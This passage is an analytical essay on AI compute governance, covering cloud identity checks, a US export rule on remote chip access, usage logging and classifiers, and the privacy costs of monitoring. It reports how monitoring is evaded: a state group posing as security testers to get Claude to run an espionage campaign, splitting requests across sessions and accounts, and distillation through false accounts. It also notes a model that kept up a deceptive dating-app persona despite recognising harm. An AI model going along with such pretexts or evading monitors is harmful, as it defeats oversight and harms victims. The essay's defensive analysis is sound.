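The United States first planned identity checks for cloud customers to fight hacking. In 2021, President Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who opens an account, whatever its size. The October 2023 executive order also called for providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models. In January 2024, the department proposed detailed rules for checking foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers renting the most computing power, because a domestic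 developer could just as well produce a dangerous model. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

Export law left a wider gap because BIS issued an opinion in January 2009, confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a data centre could therefore offer remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a licence. For example, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could lawfully rent one in Malaysia.

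Members of Congress have tried to close this gap in different ways. A bill from July 2023 would have banned support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because American cloud companies would lose business and China would be encouraged to rely on its own chips. They preferred to restrict only the largest rentals. In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That would help providers that already suspect a customer but worry about the legal risk of reporting it. Because reporting would be voluntary, providers could still avoid investigating their customers.

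The export rule of November 2026 goes much further. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule requires a company to get a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

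"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000, and linked data centres count together. This limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The US limit applies to the computing power available at one time, so the provider doesn't need to keep a running count of operations. It also applies at a much smaller scale than Egan and Heim proposed, because 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

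Although the rule is legally a control on chips, data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, "including any direct or indirect ownership or control", in the rule's words, quoted by Johnson. The duty continues after the chips are sold, so a data centre that bought them for other customers may need a licence before renting them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

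Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, which companies that relied on the old opinions may want to challenge. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule deals with chips sent abroad or already there, while the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act were concerned with US-based cloud companies.

### Customers the checks would miss

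Each provider counts only its own chip-hours. A customer that split its work equally among three companies could buy 60% more computing than the threshold allows while using little more than half the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how much computing power a customer has at any moment as well as the total, because a very high rate is suspicious even when the total is low. Splitting the work also makes training less efficient, since training runs best on one closely connected cluster.

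A provider may verify a reseller thoroughly and still know nothing about the company that uses the chips. The question about subletting is meant to cover this, but it works only if the customer answers honestly. Shell companies can also hide the real owner. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators carry out their own spot checks, which is realistic while few customers rent on this scale.

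Companies with chips on their own premises, including some of the largest AI developers, such as Google and Meta, have no cloud provider to check them. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies could monitor their internal use and keep the same records, but they would then be checking themselves. An outside inspector could still compare their figures with the number of chips they own and the electricity they use.

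The threshold also leaves out most ordinary misuse. The fraudster described earlier, who rents ten chips for a day, uses 240 chip-hours, less than 1/280,000 of the threshold. Egan and Heim accept that some small models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they would leave these to other safeguards. They also suggest combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that every account gets a light check and only the largest get the full one. A light check relies on the kind of customer information that is easiest to falsify.

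Even among powerful systems, training compute is becoming a less complete guide to capability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a smaller model can match a larger one if it uses more computing for each answer. In their example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beats the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A scheme that detects only large training runs would miss this kind of improvement. A limit on total computing power, like the one in the November rule, covers both training and inference.

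### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have carried out checks like these for decades, and the early results were poor. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers divided their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as *structuring*. Congress later made structuring a crime.

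Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US agency in charge has a much smaller budget, $229 million for 2024. These figures don't show how much criminal money the checks stop, and neither does the rise in reports after 1985, because a bank can file more reports without preventing any more laundering. To justify the American compliance cost alone, the checks would have to prevent about $41 billion of harm a year.

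Cloud companies would have an easier task than banks in one respect, because they would examine a handful of customers who each spend very large sums, while a bank has to find a few criminals among millions of customers who make similar payments. A full investigation that cost $100,000 would add less than 0.1% to a $139 million order. If cloud companies had to check every small account, their task would be much more like the banks', and their costs probably would be too.

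International cooperation supports banks' identity checks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards and names countries that fail to apply them, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. Computing has no equivalent, so a customer who objects to American checks may be able to rent from a provider in a country without them.

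### The industry's objections

Cloud companies sell confidentiality, and some offer services that make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim expect strong resistance to any rule that threatened this confidentiality, and compare it with Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016. They propose using only general records such as chip-hours. This protects trade secrets well, but the provider can't confirm a customer's stated purpose.

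Heim and colleagues see a possible way around this in *trusted execution environments*, protected areas inside a chip that outsiders can't read. A customer could use one to prove, for example, that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 chip already has one, but the methods for proving facts about AI training still need testing in commercial use.

Another objection is that strict rules would drive customers to foreign competitors. Egan and Heim reply that American companies own most of the world's large data centres and that the high threshold would affect few customers. They concede that the United States couldn't rely on this forever and would need other countries to adopt similar rules. It could press them to do so by withholding chips, although that threat weakens as other suppliers catch up.

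To identify customers who use several providers, cloud companies would have to compare their customer lists, and US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. A technique called *private set intersection* lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. US authorities have said that companies can share information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law. Egan and Heim want similar guidance for cloud computing, or a law that protects companies that share information.

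## Logging and reviewing what people do with models

A fraudster who rents ten chips for a day is using far too little computing power to trigger the identity checks that Egan and Heim proposed. If the same person uses a commercial model instead, the company that runs it receives the text of every request. *Usage logging* means recording those requests and the model's answers so that the company can find misuse and trace it to an account. The largest AI companies already do this, mostly under terms of service they write themselves.

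### From a request to a ban

Monitoring starts with the account. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, the company can demand proof of identity when an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, such as Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

Each request leaves a record. Ansari found that the large providers count its tokens and identify the account behind it. Many businesses use models through an *API*, a connection that lets their own software send requests. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for its API may contain the request, the answer and the results of automated checks.

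Those results come from *classifiers*, programs that score text for signs of a prohibited use. A classifier can block a request at once or mark it for review. Under Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API, authorised employees may review flagged material and confirm or correct the classifier's decision. Google may first email the customer to ask what the project is for. It can then limit or suspend access, and for serious violations it can close the account permanently. Google also reports some cases to the authorities.

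Misuse is hardest to catch when each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might write. But when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably collecting answers to train a rival model. Anthropic linked such accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of their requests.

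A simplified calculation shows how much linking helps. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary accounts for every one that is copying the model, and each request in the log is twice as likely to come from a copier as from an ordinary customer. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that an account belongs to a copier after n requests are

2ⁿ / 10,000.

After one request the odds are 1 to 5,000, far too low to act on. After 20 they are about 105 to 1. If the copier spreads the 20 requests over 20 accounts that the company can't link, the odds for each account stay at 1 to 5,000. Real requests from one customer resemble each other, so the evidence builds up more slowly than this. The company can combine evidence from several requests only if it stores records of them.

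### How long the records last

The consumer periods in this table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The business periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*, Google's cloud documentation, and the API terms already mentioned.

| Service | Usual retention | Main exceptions |
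|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Claude, consumer accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats: up to 2 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | No customer content for approved customers |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | Flagged content: up to 2 years; none by agreement |
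| Claude Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some Fable customers |
| Gemini API | 55 days | |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement exempt by default |

Anthropic deletes a flagged conversation after two years but may keep its safety scores for up to seven, so a record that the company suspected a user can remain for up to five years after the text is gone. Companies can also keep material longer when the law requires it. For example, a court order in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI overrode the company's usual deletion terms.

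Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company store their data. Under *zero data retention*, the provider discards a customer's requests and the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI grants this only to approved customers, who become responsible for making their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models, with notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI then keeps the content its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content.

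US law creates another exception. AI companies have to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps suspicious images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

### Monitoring without keeping the data

Under zero retention, classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't compare it with earlier ones. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that these checks were not enough for its strongest models and began keeping the requests sent to them and their answers for at least 30 days, including when customers use the models through another company's cloud.

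In August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's logging requirement. The customer's data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated systems search the data for patterns across requests. Anthropic announced a similar system the next month in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until that system was ready.

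The two designs differ in who learns about a problem. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, but not the text, and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. Under Anthropic's design, the alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. That works well when a thief has stolen a bank's login details or an employee is misusing the model, since the bank wants to know. If the customer is the offender, Anthropic would have to depend on the classifiers that check requests as they arrive and on having chosen its customers carefully, because the alerts would go to the offender.

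In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military research institute, would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic found the platform partly because its developers also used ordinary accounts.

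### What the logs have caught

Anthropic (2025) reports banning 690,000 accounts and receiving 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. *Public Data. Public Sources*, No AI Lockout's collection of companies' enforcement figures, repeats Anthropic's second-half totals of 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals, about 1,700 of which succeeded. Bans more than doubled between the two periods, which could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection.

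These totals mix trivial violations with serious ones. In a narrower study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Just over two-thirds were used to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A Chinese state-sponsored group persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm test defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

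The largest cases by volume involve *distillation*, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, most of them for MiniMax. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, but according to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar one about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month.

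By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies. At the peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. It used the results to train several of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

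How much a catch is worth depends on how early it comes. Anthropic's cases vary widely:

| Operation | How far it had gone |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's copying of Claude | 13 million exchanges, but MiniMax hadn't yet released the model it was training |
| Russian espionage against Ukraine and other countries | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records stolen from one government agency |
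| Network of fake dating apps | At least 25,000 people had chatted with AI personas in two weeks |
| Drone swarm by freelancers in Russia | Software running on real circuit boards and in simulation |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
| Chikungunya research | Classifier blocked the grant requests, but the research continued |

In most of these cases the company acted after the users had received substantial help. The classifiers had blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but the group divided its work among sessions so that no single session showed its purpose. By the time of the ban, the group had also built simulation software that runs without Claude, so closing its account couldn't stop it from using that software.

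The dating apps show a different weakness. Their instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and the deception wasn't visible in any one conversation. In a few sampled exchanges, the model's reasoning included the harm to a user who was ill or distressed, but the model kept playing its role.

### Misses and returns

None of these figures shows how much misuse the companies missed. A classifier that catches 1,000 fraudsters could be catching nearly all of them or one in a hundred. The published cases are also unrepresentative, since Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

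Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals that they can't all see, and their method could give a rough answer here. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ accounts, and m accounts appear on both lists, the total is approximately

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If classifiers find 60 offenders, investigators find 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two searches found 80 different offenders, so about 20 are undetected. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and investigations to identify the 832 accounts in its cyber study, so it may have the data for such an estimate. The estimate would be too low if skilled offenders tend to escape both searches, which seems likely.

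The companies know that many offenders come back. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days of the ban. In February, Anthropic disclosed DeepSeek's first campaign, which it counted at about 150,000 exchanges. It then attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Some of that rise may come from better detection, but the bans and publicity didn't end the copying.

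Deterrence is weak here because a foreign company that loses a false account loses little else, so the provider has to block most attempts or make each one difficult. There is some evidence that strong safeguards can do this. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract cyber abilities from Claude Fable after the model's safeguards degraded the results. But monitoring at one company can push determined users to another. Zhipu's staff moved to another American company's leading model, as well as to an older Claude model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

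### How ready the methods are

In his survey of September 2026, Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models. Fifteen received the top rating because they depend on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. The rating means only that the technology exists, so a regulator may still be unable to rely on it.

Ansari assessed that separately by asking who might try to defeat each method. The analysis combines three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the company that runs it, the person who uses it, and someone who retrains or modifies it. Existing methods work against users of low or medium ability when the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. For example, a government that controls the servers also controls the logs. Retraining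 a model can also remove its internal safeguards, although outside controls such as account bans may remain.

These ratings are largely one person's judgement, based on the documentation of four companies. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five, giving a stricter rating by one step on the other two. Ansari measures agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

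where pₒ is the share of ratings on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Agreement on five out of seven is 71%. The resulting kappa of 0.53 implies that chance alone would have produced about 39%. Ansari's main figure is 0.74, which comes from a version that counts a one-step disagreement as minor.

The count of fifteen is approximate, because five or six ratings would have changed by one step if the second rater had disagreed equally often about all twenty methods. The finding about states is better supported because it matches the companies' experience. The Chinese developers were only users of Claude, a weaker position than that of a state with its own servers, yet they collected more than 150 million answers.

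### Stronger abilities for known customers

Companies have started to decide who may use models with the most dangerous abilities before reviewing what users ask. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public with more safeguards.

Access can also vary between users of the same model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals more capable help with legitimate work that the usual safeguards might block. In return, customers who use the programme through Google's cloud have to accept logging of every request and answer for up to 30 days. That requirement doesn't apply to other customers of the same Opus and Sonnet models.

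Google's arrangement for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), its own model for this kind of work, is slightly different. Google may log requests and answers for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. Its employees can't review the logs of customers with a Cloud Master Agreement. For these customers, Google relies more on knowing who they are and on automated checks.

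The case for checking users' identity is clearest in biology, because the same experiment can help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous, and reviewers often can't tell from the text of a request which the user intends. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through, because the company had built it to keep known biological weapons away from novices. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer its strongest biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

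These checks also cover tasks too small to fall under any plausible limit on chip-hours or training compute. For example, one customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour.

But the person who passes an identity check may not be the person who sends the requests. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, attackers used a stolen API key for about three weeks, and the logs for that period would have pointed first to the key's rightful owner. Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, so those customers didn't know which company's model was answering them.

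The companies also have to decide which genuine institutions to trust. The researchers in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant any harm. Confirming their names and employers would not have settled whether a military laboratory or a state research programme should have access. Private companies are now making decisions that resemble export licensing, but they lack the intelligence a government has about applicants.

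### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for possible links to violence, and that the company had banned the account but hadn't told the police.

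OpenAI had considered referring the account to police. The company said the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack.

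The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the police announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Banning an account may be enough to stop a fraud that depends on the model. But someone planning a shooting doesn't need a chatbot to carry it out, so the log is mainly useful because the company could use it to refer the person to somebody who can act outside the service.

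Nobody can tell whether a referral would have prevented the attack. It would have given the police information that only OpenAI had, but they would still have had to judge how serious it was and what they could lawfully do. The case shows that reporting can fail even when detection works. The classifiers and reviewers had identified the account as dangerous enough to close, but referring it to the police depended on a threshold the company had set for itself.

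Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI officials later in February and said they had offered no "substantial new safety measures", paNOW reported. He said he expected companies to report credible warning signs quickly. Solomon also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts judge whether flagged conversations should go to the police. OpenAI then told the government that it had changed its practice and would now report exchanges like the shooter's. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact, according to CIPPIC, an internet-policy law clinic at the University of Ottawa.

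These were commitments by one company, which could later change its threshold again. A legal duty would cover its competitors too, but lawmakers would have to define what companies must report. The American duty to report child sexual abuse material is easier to define because the images themselves are illegal. Violent writing can be a plan, a story or a sign of distress, and the text alone may not show which. Under a broad duty, companies would also send the police many harmless users' conversations.

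The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, proposed an independent digital safety commission to act as an intermediary between AI companies and the police. Companies would send alarming conversations to trained threat assessors, who would decide what to do. Companies could then use a lower threshold for referral, since a review by an assessor is much less drastic than a visit from armed officers. The proposal also calls for clearer privacy law on when AI companies may disclose what users write, because the present uncertainty "rewards doing nothing".

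## What monitoring costs in privacy

Before an AI company can refer a user to the police, someone usually has to read private conversations. Most other instruments require much less information about people, and some require none. This table starts with the least revealing records.

| Record | What it shows | People it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity reading | How much power a building uses | None |
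| Chip location | Where a machine is | None, apart from any named owner |
| Token sales by country | How much business an AI company does there | None |
| Identity check on a large cloud customer | Birth dates, home addresses and identity-document numbers of owners and key staff | A few per customer |
| Billing records with verified names | Who paid for a model, where they were and how much they used | Every paying customer |
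| Full text of conversations | Illnesses, plans, work, family quarrels | Every user, and anyone they write about |

The people whom users write about may have no account and may never have agreed to any terms.

Taxes can also reduce privacy. Virginia can collect its electricity tax without knowing who uses the computers, but a token tax requires the AI company to know which country each customer is in. Companies that sell digital services to consumers in the EU already have to determine this for value-added tax, so the extra loss of privacy could be small. If the company reports only a total for each country, the tax office learns nothing about individuals.

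An audit needs more detailed data. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud providers collect token-level usage data so that tax authorities could check what AI companies report. They want the data to be collected in a way that preserves privacy, and they list confidentiality among the questions for further research. Timestamped token counts can be revealing even without any text. For example, they might show that someone talks to a chatbot at 3 a.m. every day.

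To apply Casar's tax to a company that runs an open-weight model, an inspector might have to search payroll records, redundancy plans and managers' emails for evidence that the model cut labour costs. Such a search is less intrusive than reading a patient's questions about an illness, but the government would learn more from it about how a business makes decisions than it would from a cloud company's identity check.

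### Most alarms are false

Suppose a billion people use an AI service and 1,000 of them are planning a serious crime. A classifier catches 99% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The number of users is realistic, since OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that over a billion people use its models each week. The other figures are illustrative.

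If π is the share of users who are offenders, s the share of offenders that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless users that it flags, the proportion of flagged users who are offenders is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The classifier flags 990 offenders and about a million harmless people, so about one flagged user in 1,000 is an offender. A second review keeps 90% of the flagged offenders and 1% of the flagged harmless people. That leaves 891 offenders and about 10,000 harmless people, so about 8% of those still flagged are offenders. The two steps together miss the other 109 offenders.

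At five minutes each, a million reviews would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 42 people. A large AI company could easily afford that. The more serious problem is that strangers would read the conversations of a million people who had done nothing wrong. If the company referred everyone who remained after the second review to the police, it would refer about 11 harmless people for each offender.

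These figures are for a single check of each user. If the company repeated the check every month and the errors were independent, the classifier would wrongly flag about 12 million people at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers and security researchers, so fewer people would come under suspicion.

The same classifier works much better in a group with a higher share of offenders. Among 10,000 customers of a specialised biology service, ten of them offenders, it would flag about ten offenders and ten harmless people. A company that offers its AI's most dangerous abilities only to known customers can investigate with far fewer false alarms. Those customers give up some privacy by proving who they are, but the company has less reason to search everyone else's conversations for misuse of those abilities.

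The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what each alarm triggers. An error rate of 0.1% may be tolerable when the result is a refused answer, which is only a nuisance, but it would be far too high for sending police to people's homes.

### A lawsuit that kept deleted chats

Companies that store conversations to catch misuse may have to keep them, or hand them over, for other reasons. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over its use of the newspaper's articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to keep the chat logs it would normally have deleted and to store them separately.

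The order affected users of ChatGPT's free version and most of its paid ones, as well as many API customers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing for them. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. A month later, OpenAI still held some chats from April to September, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

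News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' request for penalties against OpenAI, alleges that the company kept deleting chats despite the order. It says OpenAI deleted more than a million of the conversations selected as evidence and had to replace them. OpenAI disputes the publishers' account.

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted a sample of 20 million, which OpenAI refused to hand over in full. OpenAI said in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it had offered to search the sample and provide only the relevant chats. In a letter to the court quoted by Willison (2025), it argued that people who sue Google cannot search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

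District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's appeal in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he relied on three protections: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order protecting confidential material in the case.

Removing those details caused another dispute. OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 for each conversation in the sample. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version the next month. Heavier redaction protects users better but leaves less evidence. An account of a rare illness or an unusual job can identify somebody without giving a name, so lighter redaction may not be enough.

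Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. A user's chats could end up in either set without the user being under suspicion.

### What police and courts can obtain

Police demands are rising quickly from a low level. OpenAI received 13 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024. In the same half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data from 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests for the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other account information and 28 emergency requests. Anthropic received only two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts.

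OpenAI sends the authorities far more information from its own monitoring than in response to government requests. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases, nearly 900 for every government request for content.

OpenAI requires a warrant or equivalent before it gives US police the text of a chat (OpenAI, 2025). For other account information, it accepts a subpoena, a legal demand that often doesn't need a judge's approval. It also responds to valid requests in private lawsuits, and notifies the user first where the law allows (OpenAI, 2026).

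These safeguards don't apply when somebody gets the chats from the user's own phone. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot conversations. In one, a student in Missouri let police search his phone, and they found he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had damaged some cars. A defence lawyer told the reporters that most people agree to such searches.

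In private lawsuits, the opposing side can often demand the conversations. When a teenager sued several social media companies over harm to his mental health, the companies' lawyers cited his chats in court, including one in which he tried to understand a remark by his father. Users also can't rely on the confidentiality that covers a conversation with a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge ruled that a financial executive's discussions with Claude about his defence against fraud charges weren't privileged.

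Identity checks create another collection of sensitive data, including details such as dates of birth that customers can't change if they are stolen. Thieves already look for such records. The Russian espionage operation in Anthropic's report stole them from a government agency. Egan and Heim's scheme would limit this risk to a few very large customers, but if every chatbot user had to provide an identity document, a single breach could expose millions of people.

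Monitoring may also expose users' conversations to outside contractors. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users brought a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that workers at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If that is true, users' privacy also depends on how well those companies choose and supervise their staff.

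### Questions people don't ask

Monitoring can do harm even if nobody reads a particular conversation. A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear that others will find out. Someone might avoid asking a chatbot about an addiction or a violent partner, for example. If 1% of a billion users held back, monitoring would leave 10 million people without an answer that might have helped them, while catching some of the 1,000 offenders in the example.

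After the 2025 order became public, experts advised people not to share sensitive data with ChatGPT, The Decoder reported. Some companies considered the order a possible breach of their contracts with OpenAI. These reactions show that people were concerned, but not how many changed what they typed.

The court cases are weak evidence that many people still speak freely, because anyone who decided not to ask a question left no conversation for a court to read. A better test would compare the number of sensitive questions before and after a change in monitoring, using questions on neutral subjects as a control. AI companies have the data for this, but studying it would involve analysing private chats.

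### Ways to monitor with less exposure

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having employees read individual chats. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups large enough to hide any one person. Clio can show that a new kind of scam is spreading, but it's poorly suited to finding a lone offender because it has to hide any group that contains only one person.

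Deleting records sooner limits what thieves and courts can obtain. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as saying that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with".

Deleting records sooner makes slow misuse harder to recognise. In the earlier example, 20 suspicious requests raised the odds that an account was copying the model to about 105 to 1. If the copier sent one request every ten days and the company kept records for 30 days, it would see only about three at a time. The odds would then be 1 to 1,250, and the company would have no good reason to act.

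Encryption can keep the company's employees from reading the text. In November 2025, OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would make ChatGPT messages inaccessible even to OpenAI. Automated systems would look for dangers and pass only the most serious to a small team. A model normally has to process readable text, so this design may need *confidential computing*, which relies on the trusted execution environments mentioned earlier.

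This protection conflicts with the need to correct false alarms. In the example of a billion users, the second review reduced a million false alarms to about 10,000 because reviewers could read the conversations. A company that receives only an alert's category and severity has much less evidence for judging it, and may ignore serious alerts or close the accounts of many harmless people. Letting a bank investigate alerts about its own employees avoids this problem, but an ordinary ChatGPT user has no employer who could investigate.

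### What the law allows

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches but generally not a private company's review of its own service. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, but not to search for it. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for crimes, courts might treat the companies as government agents and the scans as warrantless searches. Prosecutors could then lose evidence that they could have used if the monitoring had been voluntary.

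Billing records have had weaker protection, because US courts have long held that people give up some of their privacy when they share information with a business. The Supreme Court limited that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for extensive records of a mobile phone's location. A monthly token total looks more like an ordinary bill, while a record of every request, with its time and place, is closer to those location records.

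OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants conversations with AI to have legal protection like that given to conversations with doctors and lawyers. That would help people such as the teenager and the executive in court, but it wouldn't stop a company from reading its users' chats unless the law also restricted monitoring.

EU law limits what companies may do with personal data as well as what governments may demand. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to hold personal data, must collect no more than its purpose requires and can't keep the data longer than necessary. These rules cover both identity documents and conversations.

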